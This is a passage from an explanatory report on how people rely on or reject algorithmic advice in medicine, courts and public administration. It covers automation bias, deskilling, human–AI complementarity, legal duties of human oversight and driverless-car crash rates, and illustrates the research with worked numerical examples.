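Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The readers never rated the mammograms unaided. The gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

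### When people reject good advice

Psychologists have also documented the opposite error, relying too little on automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as using MBA students' applications to predict how well they would do. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence more quickly in a model than in a person who made larger errors.

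Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 165 has moved 5 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. People gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. But national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and made less accurate estimates as a result.

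Doctors sometimes make little use of good advice too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Models and doctors' familiarity with them have changed since then, but the result shows that access to a more accurate source does not necessarily make someone much more accurate.

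Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own reading of the scan.

The second mistake can make someone too confident. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds, and the AI output also triples them. If the two are independent, the odds become 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. But if the AI output reflects only the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight when it disagrees with her and still become too confident when it agrees.

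Professional reputation is another reason to reject help. Erlei and Meub (2024) ran two online experiments in which experts could pay for an algorithmic decision aid. When experts could build a reputation with consumers, those with high ability were less likely to buy the aid than those with low ability. Without this incentive, the two groups did not differ. An expert may reasonably fear that relying on a machine will look like a lack of skill, even when it would improve their decisions.

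### Public officials and selective adherence

People may also follow advice mainly when it confirms a prejudice, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers' contracts, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that could contradict it.

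Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. In the second, which had 904 participants, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear when the third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal to test it against.

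Staff who answer calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores it should have displayed, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones.

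The staff had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history, so they had information that could reveal an error. The study shows that people can distinguish good advice from bad without being told which is which. It does not show that the staff made the best decision in each case, since nobody knows what would have happened to the children otherwise.

Radiologists sometimes correctly overrule AI too. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. That count excludes cases in which most of them accepted an AI error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when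 that opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. By contrast, teachers in the Greek experiment deferred more to a harsh mark from AI than to one from a colleague, so people do not consistently defer more to machines than to other people.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because researchers count different things. Suppose that a doctor follows 70% of all advice, whether or not it is right. A researcher who gives her only wrong advice will report 70% over-reliance, and one who gives her only right advice will report 30% under-reliance, although both have observed the same habit. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the doctor followed 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and the 20-point difference measures her ability to tell them apart. Researchers who ask only whether people trust algorithms too much or too little miss this ability.

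The studies also gave people different chances to discover errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model's forecasts alongside the real results, so they knew when it was wrong. A radiologist may not learn for years that the software missed a cancer, and may never learn it if the patient goes elsewhere. False alarms are much easier to notice. Staff who have to deal with more than 20 alerts to catch one case in time, as with the updated sepsis model, have good reason to stop responding. Staff at the same hospital could therefore ignore one system's alerts and miss whatever another system fails to flag.

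The timing of the advice probably matters as well. Logg and colleagues' participants gave their own estimate before they received the advice. The Greek teachers saw the proposed mark first, and it may have pulled their own marks towards 5 however it was labelled. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also happens when the advice comes from a person.

Finally, a person needs some evidence that the advice could be wrong, as the hotline staff had in the caller's account. A radiologist looking at an unmarked scan has the image, but to find the tumour she must do the search the software was supposed to make easier. Judging an area the software has marked takes less effort. This may be why the NHS readers handled false alarms well but missed so many unmarked cancers, although the students in the flight simulator often followed false recommendations too.

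### Losing the skill to check

The reviewers discussed so far had the skill to check the advice but sometimes failed to use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation can also erode that skill. She was writing about industrial plants, where engineers automated the tasks they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed.

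Bainbridge argued that people lose physical and mental skills they rarely use, so an operator who mostly watches will become worse at controlling the plant by hand. But the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Watching is also a poor way to stay ready, because people cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. And the first operators of an automated plant may do well only because they learned by running the old one manually, which their successors will not have done. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

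The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI for detecting growths. It compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with examinations from the three months after, both sets done without AI.

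| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The paper's proposed explanation is that doctors used to AI became less attentive when they worked without it.

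Critics replied that the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, detection was lower than before the software arrived (last row of the table). If a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without AI, loss of skill may explain only part of the fall, or none of it. Highly experienced doctors would also have had to lose a good deal of skill in about three months. A temporary change in habits, such as waiting for the software to mark something, seems more likely, and it might disappear once the doctors got used to working without AI again.

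To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow doctors for longer and randomly choose which ones can use AI. The study is a reason to run such trials, but it cannot support a precise estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

Losing a skill is a problem when the system can fail and someone must take over, or when an organisation counts on people to find the system's errors. Otherwise it may not matter. Few people mind, for example, that accountants have become slower at long division. Beginners may never acquire the skill at all, and a study that measures only the skills experienced doctors lose would not detect this. In an editorial on the NHS study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in training young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie.

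### When it is reasonable to defer

If a program is usually more accurate than the person using it, following it may be the best policy even though it will sometimes lead to errors. Suppose that a program is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, that there are two options, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 cases

- the program is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 180
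- the doctor is right and the program wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80

When the doctor and the program disagree, the program is right 180 times out of 260, or about 69% of the time. With nothing else to go on, the doctor should defer to it. But she should override it if she has a special reason to doubt it, such as noticing that it has used another patient's blood test. In cases like that, she might be right 95% of the time and the program only 50%.

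As a general rule, a doctor should defer to the program when it is more accurate than she is in cases like the one in front of her. This holds even when the two tend to err on the same cases, because cases that both get right or both get wrong do not affect which of them is right more often when they disagree. But it is hard to know how accurate each is for the relevant kind of case. A program's overall record is weak evidence of its accuracy on rare diseases or unusual patients, and the doctor may be a poor judge of her own accuracy.

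She also has to decide whether to look for a disagreement in the first place. A check is worth making if

e × s × L > c

where e is the chance that the program is wrong, s the chance that the check reveals the error, L the loss that this would prevent, and c the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors, and that preventing an error is worth 300 minutes of work. If the program is wrong in one case in 100, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.7 × 300 = 2.1 minutes and is just worthwhile. If it is wrong in one case in 200, the check is worth about one minute, and the doctor could spend the time better on something else. So a person who checks less as a system improves is not necessarily complacent.

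By this standard, the Greek teachers who left the harsh mark unchanged made a mistake. They had a list in front of them showing which answers were correct, and a quick count would have given them the right mark. The students in the flight simulator also had instruments that were always right, although reading them took attention from other tasks. It is harder to blame a radiologist for missing a faint tumour that the software did not mark, unless she cut short a search she was supposed to complete.

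Relying on software can be reasonable for a radiologist and still defeat the purpose of employing her. Suppose that the software misses 10% of cancers, a radiologist working independently misses 20%, and the hospital calls a patient back if either finds something suspicious. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 2% of cancers. If the radiologist looks only at what the software marks, at least 10% will go undetected, although the hospital still believes it has two readers. An independent search produces more false alarms and takes more of her time, so the hospital has to decide whether it wants one. If it does, it has to give her enough time to search the whole scan, and it can't judge her by how often she agrees with the software.

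Deferring to a system also stops being reasonable when it gets worse and nobody notices. A radiologist who sees a few cancers a month cannot work out the system's new error rate from her own experience. In the editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

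## Whether a person and an algorithm together do better

A radiologist who always follows her software is as accurate as the software. To do better, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. If the two together do better than either would alone, researchers call the result complementarity, or synergy. This is a stricter test than whether the software helps her, because a weak radiologist with excellent software may improve a great deal and still make more errors than the software alone.

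### The accuracy of the pair

Take a yes-or-no task in which a person sees an algorithm's advice and then decides. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, r the share of right advice that she follows, and w the share of wrong advice that she overrides. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, so

joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Suppose the algorithm is right in 80% of cases, and a reviewer follows 95% of its right advice and overrides 20% of its wrong advice. Out of 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 of the algorithm's 200 errors and spoils 40 of its 800 right answers. The pair's accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, the same as the algorithm's alone.

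The pair beats the algorithm only if a × r + (1 − a) × w is greater than a, which means that

w / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the rate at which she overrides wrong advice divided by the rate at which she overrides right advice. The better the algorithm, the higher this ratio has to be.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Ratio she must exceed | Wrong advice she must override if she also overrides 5% of right advice |
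|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | More than 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | More than 20% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 45% |
| 95% | 19 | More than 95% |
| 97% | 32 | Impossible |

In the example, she could raise the pair's accuracy to 0.86 by catching half of the errors instead of a fifth. If she still caught only a fifth but followed 99% of the right advice, the pair's accuracy would be about 0.83. Neither change would be enough for complementarity if she were right in 90% of cases without advice.

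### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine studies that used different measures, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

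| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating content such as text or images | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
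| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate, did better than the two together. Combining them worked better for creative tasks than for decisions, but only 34 of the comparisons involved creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is little help in predicting how any one system would perform.

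The baseline, which is the higher of the scores for people alone and AI alone, is slightly unfair to the pairs. Luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores, as with the optimiser's curse, and this matters most where people and AI are about equally good. The researchers could also use the results to see which of the two was better, while an employer has to know in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

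| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people lowered the AI's accuracy by four points because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. With the birds, they raised its accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review would become less useful in the long run, because people would add least to the systems that had overtaken them.

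In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had measured AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

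### Judges who override risk scores

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and little was at stake. Courts provide evidence from real decisions, because many judges see a risk score and a recommendation and can ignore both.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city with an algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have had a rate of 17.5%, her overrides raised it by 2.5 percentage points. This method separates skill from leniency, because a judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than it recommends will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at her release rate.

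On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These figures depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated it from differences in leniency between judges, who received their cases roughly at random. Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible, but it still depends on extrapolation.

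To see what the best judges did differently, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The skilled judges did better than the model of themselves, while the others did worse than theirs. When the skilled judges departed from their usual policy, they were therefore responding to something real about the defendant. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the less skilled gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not have identified the skilled judges by seniority.

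A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings at which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without it. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

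The trial could establish this even though nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended. The share of unnecessary cash bail orders is

(share who would behave well if released) − (share released who did behave well)

Randomisation makes the first share the same, on average, in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the two are compared. That leaves the share of released defendants who behaved well or badly, which is in the court's records.

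The tool alone would probably have done worse than the judge, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, who compared rankings at the judge's own release rate. The Wisconsin study tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the threshold for recommending cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often. The two places also used different tools, and the Wisconsin results are interim.

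Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who follow them get less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct. A judge who defers to avoid blame is not using what she knows about the defendant.

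*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the impact of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent".

### Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks, as in the broken leg example. Comparing their overall accuracy will not reveal this. Researchers can test for it by taking cases for which the model makes the same prediction and checking whether the expert can distinguish those that turn out differently.

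Suppose 100 patients have the same risk score, and 20 of them turn out to have a serious problem. A doctor who does not know the score admits 50 of them to hospital and sends the other 50 home. If she knows nothing relevant beyond what went into the score, each group should contain about 10 of the serious cases. If 16 are in the group she admitted and 4 in the group she sent home, she used relevant information that the score left out.

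*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which has nine inputs, to decide whether such patients need to stay in hospital. For most scores, doctors' decisions still predicted which of the patients with that score would have a serious problem, so the doctors had information that the score did not convey.

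To test whether a better model could have extracted that information from the same nine inputs, the researchers compared patients for whom all nine were identical. Doctors still seemed to add information, but the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, which was too few to establish which patients would benefit from a doctor's opinion.

Their solution was to choose a family of models that a hospital could realistically use, and group patients so that no model in the family could predict differences within a group. For simple decision trees, this reduced more than 5,000 different patient records to seven groups. Let y be the outcome and h the expert's prediction. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues prove that if none of the models has any predictive power within a group, using the expert's prediction there reduces the mean squared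 error by at least

4 × (covariance of y and h)²

The covariance measures how much the two vary together. In the example of 100 patients, let h be 1 for those the doctor admitted and 0 for the rest. The covariance is then 0.06, and the formula gives an improvement of 0.0144. A direct calculation gives the same result. Predicting 20% for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.16. Predicting 32% for the patients she admitted and 8% for the others reduces the error to 0.1456.

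The researchers also tested the method on chest X-rays. On average, doctors were no more accurate than the best models, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the hospital could identify these patients in advance.

The test assumes that the expert's decision, unlike a performative prediction, does not change the outcome. It also requires an opinion she gave before seeing the model's output, because one given afterward may partly repeat that output.

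### Dividing the cases

Once an organisation knows where its experts are better, it can use a deferral system, which passes only some cases to a person, as in the clinic's specialist reviews. The software should pass on a case with record x when

model's expected loss on x > person's expected loss on x + cost of the person's time

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 scans, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the doctor's time costs nothing extra.

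| Type of scan | Number | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 700 | 95% | 90% | Model |
| Poor image | 200 | 70% | 80% | Doctor |
| Possible rare disease | 100 | 60% | 50% | Model |

The model alone would read 865 scans correctly, and the doctor alone 840. If each type of scan goes to whichever of them is more accurate on it, the total is 665 + 160 + 60 = 885. This is complementarity, because the pair does better than either alone, even though neither ever corrects the other. The model is least accurate on possible rare diseases, but it should still keep those scans because the doctor is even less accurate on them. A system that sent the doctor the scans on which the model is least accurate would therefore increase errors. A hospital in this position should look for a specialist to read them.

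There is still little direct evidence for such arrangements. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update found that pairs did better when they divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

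Deferral also changes the person's job. A doctor who sees only poor images may work more slowly, and her accuracy on the full mix of scans may not carry over to a day of only hard ones. She also stops practising on clear images and can no longer notice if the model gets worse at them. The hospital can reduce both of these last problems by sending her a random sample of the scans the model handles, without telling her which ones they are.

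### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers have tried to help people who review each piece of advice tell right advice from wrong, most often by explaining how the system reached its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well a person and an AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone.

Explaining an AI's advice can have opposing effects on whether people follow it when it is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice and gave some of them an explanation of each recommendation. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also trusted the system more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with accepting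 more wrong advice. The researchers varied only the explanations, not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so this account of the causes is tentative.

The accuracy of a person working with an AI system can rise without the person getting better at spotting errors. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time, and a user follows 80% of its right advice and overrides 40% of its wrong advice. Together they are right 70% of the time. If an explanation makes her follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, she will follow 90% of the right advice and override 30% of the wrong. Their accuracy rises to 75% because she defers to the AI more, but the gap between how often she follows right and wrong advice is still 20 points.

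Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They gave 240 people price advice on used cars from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign of accuracy, and they ignored conflicts between the two. Explanations improved decisions, but again by making people follow the system more.

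Explanations may help people only if they also find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pairs tended to do better (g = 0.3), but this estimate came from only 24 comparisons and its interval was −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied the feedback experimentally. If the pattern holds, explanations should help more in weather forecasting, where people learn the answer the next day, than in cancer screening, where it may take years.

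Showing a doctor how confident the software is in each case can in principle help. Suppose the software is correct on 90% of the 800 cases it marks as confident and 60% of the 200 it marks as doubtful, while the doctor is correct on 70% of each group. The software alone gets 840 cases right. If she follows it on the confident cases and uses her own judgment on the doubtful ones, they get 860 right. But the software's confidence has to be accurate, and she has to know that her own accuracy is 70%.

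### A warning light for doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, the researchers in Pakistan who had shown that doctors follow a language model's errors, later tested a display of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The design was much the same as before, with 72 doctors with AI training, six written cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations.

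The new element was a "nudge", a change in how people see information that leaves their options open. Doctors in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence that a simple display can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so either could be responsible. As in the earlier trial, an unrealistically high share of cases contained errors.

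The light relies on other models to check the first model's recommendation, so it will fail when they make the same error. A doctor who learns to trust a green light may then check recommendations even less than before. If the ratings are accurate enough, a hospital could have the software withhold poorly rated recommendations, which would also help doctors who ignore the light.

### Answering first, and asking several advisers

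Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors were more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

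Whether answering first improves decisions depends on both terms of the joint-accuracy formula. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and answering first raises the share of wrong advice a doctor overrides from 20% to 40%. If attachment to her first answer also lowers the share of right advice she follows from 95% to 90%, the pair's accuracy stays at 80%. The hospital still gains a record of what she would have decided alone, which it needs for the test by Alur and colleagues and for dividing cases.

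Consulting several AI systems instead of one also has mixed effects. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers were unanimous, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

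If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. But these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were likely to share errors, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked. A program can also count the votes, so a person adds something only if she has information the advisers lack. Alur and colleagues found that doctors' judgment of X-rays added a lot of predictive value even where several models agreed.

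### Legal duties of human oversight

Lawmakers often require a person to oversee an algorithm without asking whether that person improves its decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

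Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given rights to people affected by significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI heavily influenced the decision.

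The Article 22C safeguards can leave out decisions that an official makes with a program's advice. Suppose an official reads every file but follows 98% of the program's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. If a court regards that as meaningful involvement, a claimant loses the safeguards, even though the program almost always determines the outcome.

Huq argues that an older duty can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs for a decision. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. But courts intervene only if a claimant brings a case and no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested stricter review where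 AI threatens fundamental rights, but Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt.

The researcher Ben Green objects to oversight duties more generally. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He also argued that a reviewer who cannot catch errors makes a faulty algorithm look safe and takes the blame that belongs to the officials who bought it. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

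Much of the evidence from courts and experiments supports the premise. But a tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied improved on the algorithm, and the emergency doctors could too. That is a reason to choose and train reviewers by their record rather than give up on review. Oversight also serves purposes that accuracy scores don't measure. A claimant may want someone to hear her side and answer for the decision, and an official who rarely spots an individual wrong score may still notice when a program starts rejecting everybody.

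Green's proposal is compatible with these replies, since an agency whose reviewers improve decisions should be able to prove it. Airports already run a similar test by inserting false images of weapons into the scans that security staff check. A welfare agency could put 100 cases with advice known to be wrong among an official's ordinary files, with safeguards so that no claimant suffers if she misses one. If she caught 20, the agency could estimate that she overrides about 20% of wrong advice, give or take eight points. The agency would also need to check a sample of the recommendations she rejected, because an official who overrode everything would catch all 100.

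## What full automation removes and what it introduces

If an official follows almost all of a program's recommendations, right or wrong, her agency could save her salary by letting the program decide alone. Full automation would end over-reliance, because nobody would be left to rely on the advice, but it would also remove the last person who might notice that a result made no sense. Some organisations that fully automated decisions have prevented many human errors, while others have repeated one error hundreds of thousands of times.

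### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The strongest evidence for full automation comes from driving. Many new cars can steer and brake by themselves but need an alert driver who can take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that these drivers can stop paying attention and that many trust the system too much. Waymo, a sister company of Google, avoids this problem by running taxis with nobody at the wheel.

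*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Of the eleven crash types examined, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to human drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for IIHS, covering 2021 to 2024. They have submitted the paper to a journal, but it has not yet passed peer review. Companies must report almost any contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this difference, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

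The human benchmark is the number of police-reported crashes per mile driven by people in the same urban areas and years as Waymo's driverless cars. It excludes freeways, which the cars did not use at the time. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 203 crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
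|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The results in the last two rows are compatible with no reduction. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to support any conclusion. In its running public comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, Waymo reports nine crashes with injured cyclists and estimates that human drivers would have had about 65.

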